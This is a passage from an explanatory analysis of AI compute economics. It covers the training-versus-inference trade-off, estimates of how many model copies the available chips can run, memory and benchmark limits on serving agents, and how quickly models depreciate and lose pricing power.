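At the cheapest split, a tiny move either way makes no difference to the total, so its slope at s = 0 must be zero. That requires bT = aI, which gives

training's share of compute = T ÷ (T + I) = a ÷ (a + b)

If a and b are equal, the developer should split its compute equally between training and inference. A developer that uses 1 zettaFLOP (10^21 operations) for training and 100 for inference could get the same results with 10 for each, which is about a fifth of the total compute.

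Now suppose that one order of magnitude of training compute replaces two of inference compute, and that the developer has 300 zettaFLOP. If it spends 150 on each, it can raise training by 0.1 orders of magnitude and cut inference by 0.2, getting the same performance for about 283 zettaFLOP. The formula gives 200 for training and 100 for inference. From that split, the same change would raise the total to about 315, and any other change that kept performance constant would also raise it.

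The split between training and inference compute is not very sensitive to the exchange rate. The 2023 figures for overtraining (1.2 orders of magnitude more training compute for 0.7 less inference compute) give training 37 per cent of the total, and those for repeated sampling, when checking the samples takes little compute, give it 67 per cent. For one side to get ten times as much compute as the other, the exchange rate would have to be ten orders of magnitude of one for one order of the other. Strictly, the formula requires the exchange rate at the developer's current position, but the 2023 figures describe the widest exchange anyone had found.

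According to Epoch AI, the main way the result could fail is that the techniques run out. If a developer has already shrunk its model as far as it can and demand keeps growing, further training can't replace more inference, and inference will take most of the compute. Developers also have to choose a model before they know how popular it will be. Future computing is likely to be cheaper, which favours inference, and memory speed may limit inference more than training. The result also depends on what counts as training. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* found that experiments and other research used most of the development compute at two Chinese companies.

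Erdil's calculation also holds performance constant, but developers usually train better models to attract more work. Hao and Merrill model a monopolist that chooses the size of its model, n, and the number of tokens it sells. With w, f and δ describing demand, the most profitable number of tokens is

[w × f(q) − 2n ÷ E] ÷ 2δ

where q is the model's quality, E is the number of operations a dollar buys, and δ is how quickly the price falls as the company sells more. The term 2n ÷ E is the cost of running the model for one token. A larger model therefore leads to more copies only if its better quality adds more to what customers will pay than its size adds to the cost of running it. To make the mathematics manageable, Hao and Merrill assume that size and training data are useful only in fixed proportions. Overtraining never pays under that assumption, so their model is more useful for thinking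 about demand than about the trade-off itself.

### Increasing returns from training once

In March 2025, Erdil and Besiroglu used the trade-off to ask what happens when a developer's whole stock of compute grows. Their argument for Epoch AI starts from two assumptions. One is that twice as many copies of a model produce twice as much, so that output is I × g(T), where g(T) is what a unit of inference compute produces after training T. The other is that a developer can divide training by any factor x and keep the same output if it multiplies inference by x^c. Choosing x = T reduces training to a single unit and raises inference to I × T^c, so output must be proportional to

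I × T^c

The exponent c is the number of orders of magnitude of inference compute that one order of magnitude of training compute replaces, or a ÷ b in the notation above. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that c is around 1, with considerable uncertainty. Doubling both kinds of compute multiplies output by 2^(1 + c), which is 4 if c is 1. In that case, the developer has twice as much compute for running copies and each copy needs half as much for the same work, so the developer can run four times as many copies. With the 2023 figures for overtraining, c is about 0.6 and output roughly triples. A company that hired twice as many people and gave each of them the same training as before would only double its output.

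The formula has the same form as the earlier one for the value of training, but with c replacing the illustrative power of 0.25. There is a best amount to spend on training when the power is 0.25, but when it is 1, spending more is always better if training is worth paying for at all. In practice, falling prices or the limits of the trade-off would stop the spending.

Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that training compute can be traded against inference compute only over a few orders of magnitude. Their finding of increasing returns to compute still holds if developers keep training and inference in roughly constant proportion, because developers then never need an extreme trade. But returns can't keep increasing forever, because producing an original token takes at least about one operation, and a formula in which compute per token keeps falling would eventually go below that limit. At some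 point, more training also stops improving performance on any given task. They therefore expect increasing returns to last for some number of doublings of compute. Their analysis leaves out the fall in prices that extra output would cause.

Erdil and Besiroglu also describe a simple economy in which AI systems make computer chips and all the chips go back into AI. Each time the stock of chips doubles, training doubles too, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^c, so growth keeps accelerating. This is Karnofsky's loop of copies leading to more copies, with better training in place of new ideas. They call it a toy model because its chips never wear out and output always rises in proportion to the number of AI workers.

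### Ord's argument that there will be fewer copies

Once a developer finishes training a model, it can use the same chips to run copies of it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has estimated that this would allow millions of copies. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (February 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that the number could be much lower if progress comes from spending more compute on each task. He expected this shift to reduce the impact of the first human-level models. He developed the case in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (October 2025), a technical report for the research organisation GovAI. Ord calculates that if a model needs 100 times as much inference compute to match one that reached the same ability through training, the developer can run only 1 per cent as many copies of it, such as 20,000 instead of two million.

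Ord notes that the developer could instead run the original number of copies at a hundredth of the speed. This description often fits better, because a copy that reasons for longer before answering uses about the same compute per second but finishes fewer tasks. Either way, total daily work falls by a factor of 100.

Ord also points out that each tenfold increase in inference compute could multiply the cost of using a model by up to ten. The first AI systems able to do a job as well as a person might then cost more than the person. Companies would have little reason to deploy many copies, and there would be less profit to spend on chips for more copies. He sees a possible benefit in this, because researchers and governments could study such systems before they changed the economy.

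The figure of 1 per cent probably exaggerates the difference, because it assumes that the better-trained model is no more expensive to run. More training usually means a larger model. Ord estimates that ten times as much inference improves performance about as much as 3 to 10 times as much pre-training, so 100 times as much inference is worth roughly 10 to 100 times as much pre-training. A Chinchilla-optimal model with that much extra training compute would have about 3 to 10 times as many parameters, and each copy would cost 3 to 10 times as much to run. Inference scaling would then leave about 3 to 10 per cent as many copies as training would, unless the developer kept the better-trained model smaller by overtraining it.

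Higher spending on a task doesn't always mean fewer copies. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (Greenblatt, 2026) separates spending more on the same work from doing more work. If a copy uses ten times as much compute to finish a project that would take a person ten times as long, its cost relative to a human worker's is unchanged. Ord's argument applies when that relative cost rises. Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 came from models completing larger tasks at similar relative cost, though his charts use invented data to illustrate the idea. Ord replied that the cost per hour of work was also rising in some cases, even at the point where models gave the best value. The test results they discussed can't settle the question because, as Greenblatt pointed out and Ord accepted, they came from stopping agents early rather than asking them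 to limit their spending.

### Putting the reasoning back into the weights

A developer can also use heavy inference during training, by letting a model reason or search at length and then training a new model to give the same answers without the extra work. Ord explains how DeepMind did this with AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go without studying human games. In each round, two copies of the network played 25,000 games, running the network thousands of times to search through possible moves. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen, and used the improved network to guide the search in the next round.

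After 40 days and 29 million games, the program had an Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) of 5,185 with search, while the best human players were in the low 3,000s. Without search it still reached 3,055, about the level of a professional. Playing at that level no longer required thousands of calls to the network for every move. The searching had been done during training instead, so the same chips could play far more games at once.

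If this worked as well for language models, it would reverse the fall in the number of copies. A developer would run a few expensive copies to produce training data and then deploy many cheap copies of the distilled model. Ord thinks this could greatly speed up AI progress, but he lists several ways it could fail. For instance, distillation might soon stop helping or require a larger model in every round. In October 2025, he had not seen any company succeed with it for language models. In August 2026, Ruiloba Portilla could not tell from public data whether any company was doing it.

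The savings from distillation also depend on what the new model learns to imitate. In Ord's version, it learns to give the final answer directly, so it no longer uses compute for reasoning. If it also learns to imitate the written reasoning, it may be smaller and use less compute per token, but it will still write at length, so distillation recovers only some of the lost copies. The reasoning models in *Scale or Reason?* were trained this way and wrote 7 to 15 times as much as ordinary ones.

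### Changes since Ord's argument

Epoch AI replied to Ord in February 2026 that even if a new ability is expensive at first, its cost has tended to fall quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million to reach the same score. Each of its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only by about a factor of three in those eight months. Epoch AI roughly estimates that, across tasks, the cost of a given level of ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year.

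At that rate, a hundredfold increase in running costs would disappear in two to three years. Part of the fall in cost comes from cheaper hardware, however, so it is a better guide to how many copies a dollar can buy than to how many fit on a particular chip. The rate is also uncertain. Ruiloba Portilla found that the cost of running one group of tests fell by a median factor of 73 a year, but other ways of averaging the same data gave factors from 27 to 32,000. Epoch AI cautions that the decline may slow once models approach the smallest size that still works well.

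Researchers also disagree about whether training can replace long reasoning more directly. Ord compared two charts that OpenAI published with o1 and concluded that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts, would need 10,000 times more compute to match the benefit of 100 times more inference. Epoch AI replied that the charts contain few points and no numbers on the compute axis, and that better training methods have probably reduced the training compute needed since then. Even at Ord's rate of four orders of magnitude of training for two of inference, the cheapest split would give reinforcement learning a third of the compute.

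Developers have also been making models smaller relative to their training compute. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the number of parameters, as a share of the Chinchilla-optimal number, falls by about 42 per cent a year. Models can still grow in absolute terms. If training compute grew fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimated for 2020 to 2024, the optimal size would rise by a factor of about 2.2 a year and the actual size by about 30 per cent. Overtraining would then offset most of the reduction in copies per chip caused by growth in training compute.

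Users now make part of the choice themselves. *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 in three sizes, each with five or six settings for how hard the model should reason. A few demanding tasks can greatly increase total compute use. If 1 per cent of tasks used 1,000 times the normal amount of compute, they would take about 91 per cent of the total, and the same chips could handle only about one eleventh as many tasks.

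## How many copies the available chips can run

Early forecasts of the number of copies were mostly based on the cluster that trained the model, which is available for other work once training ends. More recent estimates are based on the supply of chips and the number of agents each chip can serve.

### The release-day calculation

Suppose that N parameters take part in processing each token, and that a developer trains the model on D tokens over S days. At six operations per parameter per token, the cluster performs 6ND ÷ S operations a day. Running the model takes about 2N operations per token, so once training ends the same cluster can process

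(6ND ÷ S) ÷ 2N = 3D ÷ S

tokens a day. The size of the model cancels out. A model twice as large takes twice as much computing per token to run, but training it on the same data in the same time also takes a cluster twice as fast.

A cluster that trained a model on 30 trillion tokens in 100 days therefore has capacity for 900 billion tokens a day for inference. If each copy uses 10 million tokens a day, or about 116 a second, the cluster can run 90,000 copies at once. A developer that finished the same training in 50 days would have needed twice as many chips and could run 180,000 copies.

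Overtraining and using more training compute both raise the number of copies, because both increase D, the number of training tokens. At the Chinchilla-optimal ratio, a developer with 100 times as much training compute can train on ten times as many tokens. If both training runs took equally long, the developer could run ten times as many copies of the model trained with more compute.

These numbers are rough. Chips usually do more useful arithmetic in training than in inference, but the calculation treats the two as equal. If training used 40 per cent of the chips' theoretical capacity and inference used 10 per cent, the 90,000 copies would fall to 22,500. The 10 million tokens also include everything a copy reads, so a coding agent that reads nine tokens for every one it writes would write only a million tokens a day.

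A developer usually also has chips outside the training cluster that already serve customers, and final training runs take only a small part of its research computing. But it may want the cluster back to train a successor, and if it rented the chips, it must keep paying for them. The release-day figure shows that enough hardware exists to run many copies, but the developer may not use it that way.

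### Forecasts of the number of copies

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky estimated how many copies could run of a future AI system able to do any intellectual work a person could do remotely. His figures came from a report by Ajeya Cotra, which used the human brain as one guide to how much computing such a system would need. He assumed 10^30 operations to train the system and 10^14 operations a second to run it. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. He concluded that the developer could run several hundred million copies for about a year each, equal to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population.

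The compute that trained the model in the release-day example could run its 90,000 copies for 100 days, or about 25,000 copy-years. Karnofsky's total is about 13,000 times larger because he assumed much more training compute relative to the compute needed to run each copy. If each copy processes 116 tokens a second, his ratio corresponds to training on about 400 quadrillion tokens instead of 30 trillion.

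In *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs*, Finnveden (2023) imagined a Chinchilla-optimal training run for a language model that used a quarter of the world's AI chips for a year. He calculated that the same chips could then produce about 23 million tokens a second, enough for roughly 500,000 streams of 50 tokens a second. He inferred that a great deal of mediocre or specialised AI thinking would change the world before any one system was better than human experts in general.

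Finnveden's formula can also give much larger numbers. Learning to do long tasks might require long training examples, each taking as much computing as thousands of tokens. That would increase the computing needed to train the model but not to run it. For a model with 100 trillion parameters, three months of training and hour-long examples, he got about a trillion tokens a second. Nobody had trained a model that way, so choosing between these numbers meant guessing how future systems would learn.

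Later forecasts assume that each copy works faster than a person. Amodei's estimate of millions of copies, which he repeated in *The Adolescence of Technology*, is for the training clusters he expected by about 2027, with each copy working at 10 to 100 times human speed. If people think at about 380 words a minute, a million copies at ten times that speed would need around eight times the capacity of the cluster in the release-day example. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of rapid AI progress, predicts that a leading company will run about a million superintelligent copies by the end of 2027, each thinking at 50 times human speed. Together they would use 6 per cent of the company's compute, mostly on chips designed for inference.

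Greenblatt expected far fewer AIs at first, because the earliest systems to match top experts might do so through inference scaling. In *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs* (2024), he supposed that a company had $15 million worth of compute an hour, that an expert cost $300 an hour, and that AI cost ten times as much for the same work. The company could then afford the equivalent of 5,000 experts at any moment. He multiplied this by four, to 20,000, because AI systems can work nights and weekends.

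| Forecast | Compute assumed | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | As much as training used | Copies running for a year | Several hundred million |
| Finnveden | A quarter of the world's AI chips | Streams of 50 tokens a second | About 500,000 |
| Amodei | The training cluster | Copies at 10 to 100 times human speed | Millions |
| AI 2027 | 6 per cent of one company's compute | Copies at 50 times human speed | About 1 million |
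| Greenblatt | One company's compute | Equivalents of top human experts | 20,000 |

The estimates differ partly because they count copies that run at different speeds. AI 2027's copies each think at 500 words a second, so a million of them would produce as many tokens as about 13 million of Finnveden's streams. But AI 2027 runs its copies on a small part of one company's chips, while Finnveden's estimate uses a quarter of the world's. The rest of the difference comes from expected improvements in chips and algorithms.

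Greenblatt's number is low because he assumed a high price for AI. If AI cost a hundredth as much as a human, his formula would give 20 million for the same budget. He did not expect AI to stay that expensive for long, and thought the period could plausibly last three months or less. If efficiency improved fiftyfold in a year, 20,000 equivalents would become a million.

A later comment on Finnveden's post pointed out that models had become faster and that 100 tokens a second was now common. At that speed, his 23 million tokens a second would supply only about 230,000 streams, though the total output would be the same.

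### Memory for each copy

All these forecasts depend heavily on counting arithmetic operations, but a running copy also needs memory for its KV cache. In Llama 3 70B, each token adds 640 pairs of key and value vectors, which take up about a third of a megabyte at two bytes per number. A conversation of 100,000 tokens therefore needs about 33 gigabytes, almost a quarter as much as the model's weights.

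A machine with eight H100 GPUs has 640 gigabytes of memory, 80 per GPU. The weights of a model built like Llama 3 70B take up 140 gigabytes, which leaves about 500 for the copies' contexts. That is enough for 15 copies with 100,000 tokens of context each, or 150 copies with 10,000 each. A copy with the longer context uses ten times as much of this memory, even if it writes no faster.

Memory speed matters as well as memory size. To write one more token for every copy, the GPUs have to read the weights once and each copy's cache in full. With 15 long conversations, that is about 630 gigabytes. Eight H100s can together read around 27 terabytes a second, so each copy gets at most about 43 tokens a second and the machine produces about 640 in total. With 150 shorter conversations, the GPUs read the same amount of data for each round of tokens, so each copy runs at the same speed, but the machine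 produces about 6,400 tokens a second.

In both cases the GPUs spend most of their time waiting for data from memory. They use about 3 per cent of their arithmetic capacity with the long conversations and 13 per cent with the shorter ones. Epoch AI notes that memory speed is typically the limit when a model generates text with a long context, but not when it processes the input, because it can process many input tokens together. Epoch AI makes a crude allowance for this by assuming that inference uses only 5 to 30 per cent of theoretical capacity.

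These limits greatly reduce the number of copies in the release-day example. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 30 trillion tokens in 100 days would take about 3,700 H100s running at 40 per cent of capacity. Those GPUs would make up about 460 machines, which could hold about 7,000 copies with 100,000 tokens of context each, compared with 90,000 copies if arithmetic were the only limit. With 10,000 tokens of context each, the machines could hold about 69,000 copies, but each would run at 43 tokens a second instead of 116.

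Developers can loosen these limits by storing the weights and caches in 8 bits per number instead of 16, which would more than double how many conversations fit. Newer model designs also compress the cache. If thousands of agents begin with the same instructions, the machine can store the part of the cache that covers those instructions just once.

An agent that is waiting for a program to finish does no computation, but its cache still takes up memory. The operator can leave the cache there, move it to slower storage, or delete it and have the model read the whole conversation again later. Each option takes up memory, time or computation, and agents pause often because they use tools.

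Memory is also a reason not to use many different models. A commenter on *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (2024) objected that 1.2 million identical copies would perform worse than a collection of models trained for different subjects. That may be right, but each specialised model would need memory for its own weights, and each time a chip read those weights from memory, fewer copies could use them.

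### Measuring chips by the agents they can serve

Running agents on real hardware and counting them is a direct way to deal with these complications. The AA-AgentPerf benchmark replays recorded coding sessions, in which a model alternates between reasoning and using tools, and measures how many of them a system can handle at once. The system must meet set targets for how soon it starts to answer and how fast it writes, according to NVIDIA's account of the results.

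NVIDIA's GB300 served 57.5 agents per GPU with the model DeepSeek V4 Pro, while its older H200 served 1.4, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*. The GB300 served about 41 times as many agents, although it does only about 2.5 times as much 8-bit arithmetic per second and has about twice as much memory. The gap is smaller per megawatt, at about 61,400 agents for the GB300 and 2,600 for the H200.

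NVIDIA attributes the result partly to the fast links that join 72 GB300s into a single system. Suppose a model's weights take up 900 gigabytes. Eight H200s have about 1,130 gigabytes of memory between them, which leaves less than 30 per GPU for caches. A rack of 72 GB300s has about 20,000 gigabytes, which leaves about 265 per GPU. The newer GPU has twice the memory but more than nine times the room for the copies' caches, because the weights are spread across more GPUs.

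The speed target probably also widens the gap. A chip that can barely generate text fast enough for one agent scores very low, even if it could serve many slower agents. The factor of 41 therefore applies to fast coding agents and could be much smaller for work that can wait overnight.

Epoch AI has tried to account for these differences in its figures for the world's chip supply. Its Inference Performance Index, described in *AI chips*, rates hardware by memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic speed. Epoch AI notes that the H200 has 76 per cent more memory than the H100 but the same arithmetic speed, so comparing the two by arithmetic speed alone would miss the difference.

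Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that, by this index, the world's capacity to run agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6. Each unit of computing capacity could therefore serve about 77 per cent more agents than before. If the chips could run a million agents at the start of that year, they could run 4.6 million at the end, whereas a forecast based only on 8-bit computing capacity would give 2.6 million.

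Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing capacity added each quarter has also grown, by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from about six in 2023. The index may not keep growing faster than arithmetic capacity by the same margin, because part of the recent gain came from a change of chip generation.

### OpenAI's seven million digital workers

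In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many digital workers OpenAI could deploy, starting with the number of tokens OpenAI could process a day. OpenAI's inference chips could perform about 10^25 operations a day, and Epoch AI thought GPT-5 needed 100 billion to 600 billion operations per token, which gave 10 trillion to 100 trillion tokens a day. A second calculation used ChatGPT's roughly 4 billion daily messages. At 4,000 tokens per message, plus 25% more for customers who use the model through their own software, the total was about 20 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI combined the two estimates and got a median of 19 trillion.

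The number of AI workers OpenAI could supply depends on how many tokens a day's work takes. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through the equivalent of about 240,000 tokens. At that rate, OpenAI could supply 80 million workers. But GPT-5 might need more tokens than a person to do the same job. On software tasks from the AI evaluator METR that take people an hour, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to a million tokens. An eight-hour day of such tasks would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI could supply only 2.4 million to 24 million workers.

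Combining the two approaches gave a median of 7 million copies, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. An abstract of the same post gives "tens of millions", which suggests that Epoch AI changed its central estimate. Both figures are well within the interval.

Epoch AI also divided OpenAI's computing power by the 10^15 operations a second that some researchers attribute to a human brain, which gave only about 100,000 workers. The brain comparison is a poor guide here because a language model can do some tasks with much less computing than a brain uses, and cannot do others at all. For the same reason, Epoch AI applied its estimate only to tasks AI could already perform, and did not conclude that OpenAI could replace 7 million employees.

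Any such estimate depends heavily on the unit used. The table divides the release-day cluster's 900 billion tokens a day in several ways.

| Unit | Tokens a day for each | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Copy in the release-day example | 10 million | 90,000 |
| Worker, by METR's tasks (high token use) | 8 million | 112,500 |
| Copy writing 50 tokens a second nonstop | 4.3 million | 208,000 |
| Worker, by METR's tasks (low token use) | 800,000 | 1.1 million |
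| Worker, by speed of thought | 240,000 | 3.75 million |

The first and third rows count copies running at once, or concurrent agents. The others count worker-equivalents, the number of people who would produce the same output in a normal working day. If each copy runs faster, fewer copies are needed for the same output, but the number of worker-equivalents doesn't change. For example, OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens a day is about 220 million a second. That would take 4.4 million copies at 50 tokens a second or 2.2 million at 100, and would equal 7 million worker-equivalents in both cases.

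The estimate also mixes capacity with use, because the chip calculation gives the number of tokens OpenAI could produce and the message calculation gives the number it was already producing for customers. The two results are close, but the second depends on an assumed message length. If messages averaged 1,000 tokens instead of 4,000, estimated use would fall to 5 trillion tokens a day, and the chips would have a lot of spare capacity.

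### Chips made through 2027

A year later, Epoch AI's *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimated how many agents the world's new chips could support. Li and Bye started with high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, because its supply limits chip production. They used projected shipments between 2025 and 2027 to work out how many GB300-equivalent GPUs the industry could produce, then multiplied by the number of agents each GPU could run at once.

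With the most capable models, the agents would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is cheaper to run, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents at once, and they would work as many hours as 8 billion employees. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

A week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40 of them, so an agent that runs continuously counts as 4.2 employees. Dividing the range for top models by 4.2 gives about 33 million to 167 million agents running at once. DeepSeek V4 Pro can therefore run in roughly 11 to 57 times as many copies on the same hardware, a much larger difference than most plausible errors in the chip forecast would make.

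If Li and Bye used the benchmark result of 57.5 agents per GB300, their estimate of 1.9 billion agents implies about 33 million GPUs. Each GPU would run only one to five agents with a top model. A change in how efficiently developers serve top models could easily change the total number of agents running them by tens of millions.

An hour of an agent's time may be worth much more or much less than an hour of a person's. Li and Bye compared only hours, though they acknowledged that agents can work much faster than people but that the quality of their work varies. The 2025 estimate was based on how many tokens a task takes, in an attempt to allow for these differences. The increase from 7 million workers to hundreds of millions does not measure a year's growth, because the first number covers one company's inference chips, while the second covers three years of the whole industry's production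 and is based on a different definition of a worker.

The later estimate also describes chips that mostly did not yet exist. Li and Bye warned that data centre construction could delay the chips' use. Not every chip will run agents, either. Li and Bye's calculation of possible revenue assumed that only 20 per cent of the compute would serve paying customers. Top models running on that share would provide the working hours of 28 million to 140 million employees.

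Other work may take much of the remaining compute. Developers need chips for training and experiments, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that most of the world's AI computing probably does not go to frontier AI. A company could rent more of those chips to run its models, but it would have to outbid their current users and find enough customers for so many agents.

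Counts of open sessions also overstate use. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) points out that an AI system often spends most of a session waiting for a person's next instruction. If each system works for ten minutes of every hour, a company with a million open sessions needs enough computing power to run about 167,000 at a time, though it may still need memory for all of them. Demand also varies over the day, so a company that buys enough chips for its busiest hour will have idle ones at night. Few direct counts of working agents exist, although Anthropic has counted those it runs internally.

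## Depreciation, retraining and learning on the job

A chip that works for five years can outlast many of the models that run on it. A developer has to recover the cost of training a model while it is still worth running, and a customer who prepares copies for a particular job has to recover the cost of that preparation in the same period.

### Forgetting and obsolescence

People forget skills they do not practise. In *Time Out of Work and Skill Depreciation*, Edin and Gustavsson (2008) compared literacy tests that the same Swedish adults took twice in the 1990s, and found that a full year out of work was associated with a drop of about five percentiles in the distribution of scores.

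Skills that people practise can still become obsolete. In *STEM Careers and Technological Change* (2018), Deming and Noray found that the extra pay from an applied degree such as engineering or computer science falls by more than half in the first ten years of work. Most of these graduates were working, so forgetting is an unlikely explanation. Deming and Noray attribute the fall to new technology, which changes the skills employers want. A halving over ten years is a loss of about 7 per cent a year.

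A trained model's weights stay the same however long it runs or sits in storage, so a copy started from the same file in ten years would work as well as one started today. Almost all of a model's loss of value therefore comes from obsolescence. Its knowledge of events stops at the end of training and gradually goes out of date, but it usually loses more value because a better or cheaper model becomes available.

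Retraining is also much cheaper per worker for AI than for people. If a new tax law takes an accountant 20 hours to learn, 100,000 accountants will spend two million hours on it. A developer can train one model on the new law and then replace the file behind 100,000 copies. Training on new material sometimes overwrites older skills, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting, but the developer still has the old file and can go back to it.

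### How long models last

GPT-5 was OpenAI's main model from 7 August 2025 until GPT-5.2 replaced it on 11 December. *Can AI companies become profitable?*, an Epoch AI analysis by Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), says Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three months. GPT-5 left ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, six months after its release, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. GPT-5.1 followed on 11 March, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

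Models last longer in OpenAI's API, which other companies use to build them into software. A *Deprecation notice* on the company's developer forum listed model versions dated December 2024 to March 2025 that would shut down on 23 July 2026, after 16 to 19 months. Most were audio or search versions, so they may not be typical. OpenAI also scheduled an image model dated 16 December 2025 to shut down on 1 December 2026, less than a year later.

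Most users leave a model well before it is shut down. OpenAI said that only 0.1 per cent of daily users still relied on GPT-4o in January 2026, when it announced the model's retirement from ChatGPT (Tech Digest, 2026). Some users had moved because OpenAI makes newer models the default. A model may therefore be available for a year and a half but get most of its use in a few months.

A developer whose models fall behind also wins less new business. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) considered this disappointing for the company. He blamed the slower growth on a period when its models were weaker relative to OpenAI's, though he also mentioned customers' concerns about data retention and a possible seasonal dip.

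### Falling prices for the same performance

Prices show how quickly competitors catch up with a given level of ability. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) measured the cost of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023, that cost has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter, or a factor of 13 a year, which is faster than the factor of 5 to 10 that Epoch AI suggested in February 2026.

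*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, the summary of that report (Roodman and Bye, 2026), gives an example from GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. In January 2025, scoring 75 per cent with a new OpenAI reasoning model cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for about 0.04 cents a question.

The price of a new level of performance falls fastest at the start. Roodman and Bye estimate that it falls by 66 per cent a quarter when a model first reaches a given score and by 32 per cent a quarter two years later. They suggest that developers can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors match it, which would make the highest margins short-lived.

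*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a much slower decline. Zhu collected 21,024 list prices, estimated each model's capability from its benchmark scores, and calculated how the price per token changed at constant capability. The price fell by about 40 per cent a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95 per cent interval from 10 to 59 per cent, but it did not fall in the first seven months of 2026.

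The two studies measure different things. Roodman follows the cheapest model that reaches a given score and uses the cost of the whole answer, so a model that needs fewer tokens counts as cheaper. Zhu's main index also includes expensive models and uses the price per token. Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task and could not establish a decline. But the token counts came from a single measurement in mid-2026, and the analysis covered only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest prices in Roodman's data, so Zhu says it can't be used to test Roodman's result.

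Roodman's rate is the better guide for a customer who can easily switch to the cheapest adequate model. Zhu's is probably closer to what a typical seller faces. Suppose running costs are half of a model's price and the developer must match a falling market price. If the running costs stay the same, the margin disappears after about three months at Roodman's rate and 16 months at Zhu's. Cheaper chips and better software would lower the old model's running costs too, so it would stay profitable for longer.

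Developers rarely match the falling price. In Zhu's data, the list prices of models already on sale fell by only about 7 per cent a year, and the rest of the decline came from new models that offered more capability for similar money. Half of it came in two months, February and September 2025. An ageing model therefore loses customers more than it drops in price, so its developer runs fewer copies of it.

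Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's summary, objected that investors are subsidising AI companies, so prices may have fallen faster than costs. That would matter for forecasting how cheap AI can become. It matters less to the developer of an old model, which loses customers to a cheaper rival whether the low price comes from efficiency or investors' money.

Open models also limit how long a developer can charge for a given ability. Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer GPU trail the best models by a year or less. After that, a customer can get similar performance at home for little more than the cost of hardware and electricity.

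### Whether single models have paid for themselves

Amodei argues that each of Anthropic's models can be a good investment even while the company loses money. In an example reported by The Decoder, a model that cost $100 million to train in 2023 brings in $200 million in 2024. That same year, the company spends $1 billion on the model's successor and loses $800 million. In February 2026, he gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a version that includes the cost of running the model. A model that cost $1 billion to train earns $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, which leaves a profit of $2 billion. But the company is already spending $10 billion on the next model.

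Amodei described these numbers as stylised. Sevilla and colleagues provide the best public test with real figures, analysing GPT-5's four months as OpenAI's main model. OpenAI took in about $6 billion over that period and spent about $4 billion on inference, leaving a gross profit of about $2 billion. In the four months before GPT-5's release, OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development. At that rate of gross profit, GPT-5 would have needed ten months to pay back the $5 billion.

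The $4 billion includes the cost of serving free ChatGPT users, which Sevilla and colleagues put at 40 to 50 per cent of the total. Counting that cost as advertising raises GPT-5's gross profit to between $3.6 billion and $4 billion, still less than $5 billion. Staff, marketing and administration cost about another $1.7 billion. With those included, OpenAI roughly broke even before paying for any research, and selling GPT-5 for longer at the same margin would not have helped much.

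The result depends heavily on which research is counted toward GPT-5. Some of the $5 billion paid for work that will help later models, which makes GPT-5 look worse than it was, but GPT-5 also relied on research from before those four months. The $6 billion revenue figure is too broad because it covers everything OpenAI sold, and OpenAI does not publish accounts for each model. The analysis is decent evidence that four months was too short, but it can't give GPT-5's exact loss.

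Patel raised a more basic objection to Amodei's accounting. A developer that stopped training new models would make money for a couple of months and then lose its margin, because it would no longer have the best model. On this view, training the next model is part of the cost of staying in business.

Amodei replied that the tenfold increases in training cost can't continue, because eventually there won't be enough money in the economy. Once each model costs about as much as the one before, the profit on one can pay for the next. He expects three or four developers to survive because entering the industry is expensive. He also thinks their models differ enough to keep prices above cost. Patel answered that the profit margin still depends on being ahead of the alternatives, so developers would have to keep making progress forever.

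Amodei's method is a reasonable way to judge whether a past training run paid off. But his prediction of profits holds only if each model earns back its cost before the next one replaces it, and GPT-5 probably didn't. Sevilla and colleagues still think AI companies could become profitable, because revenue is growing quickly and investors often accept early losses.

### Shorter lives and more copies

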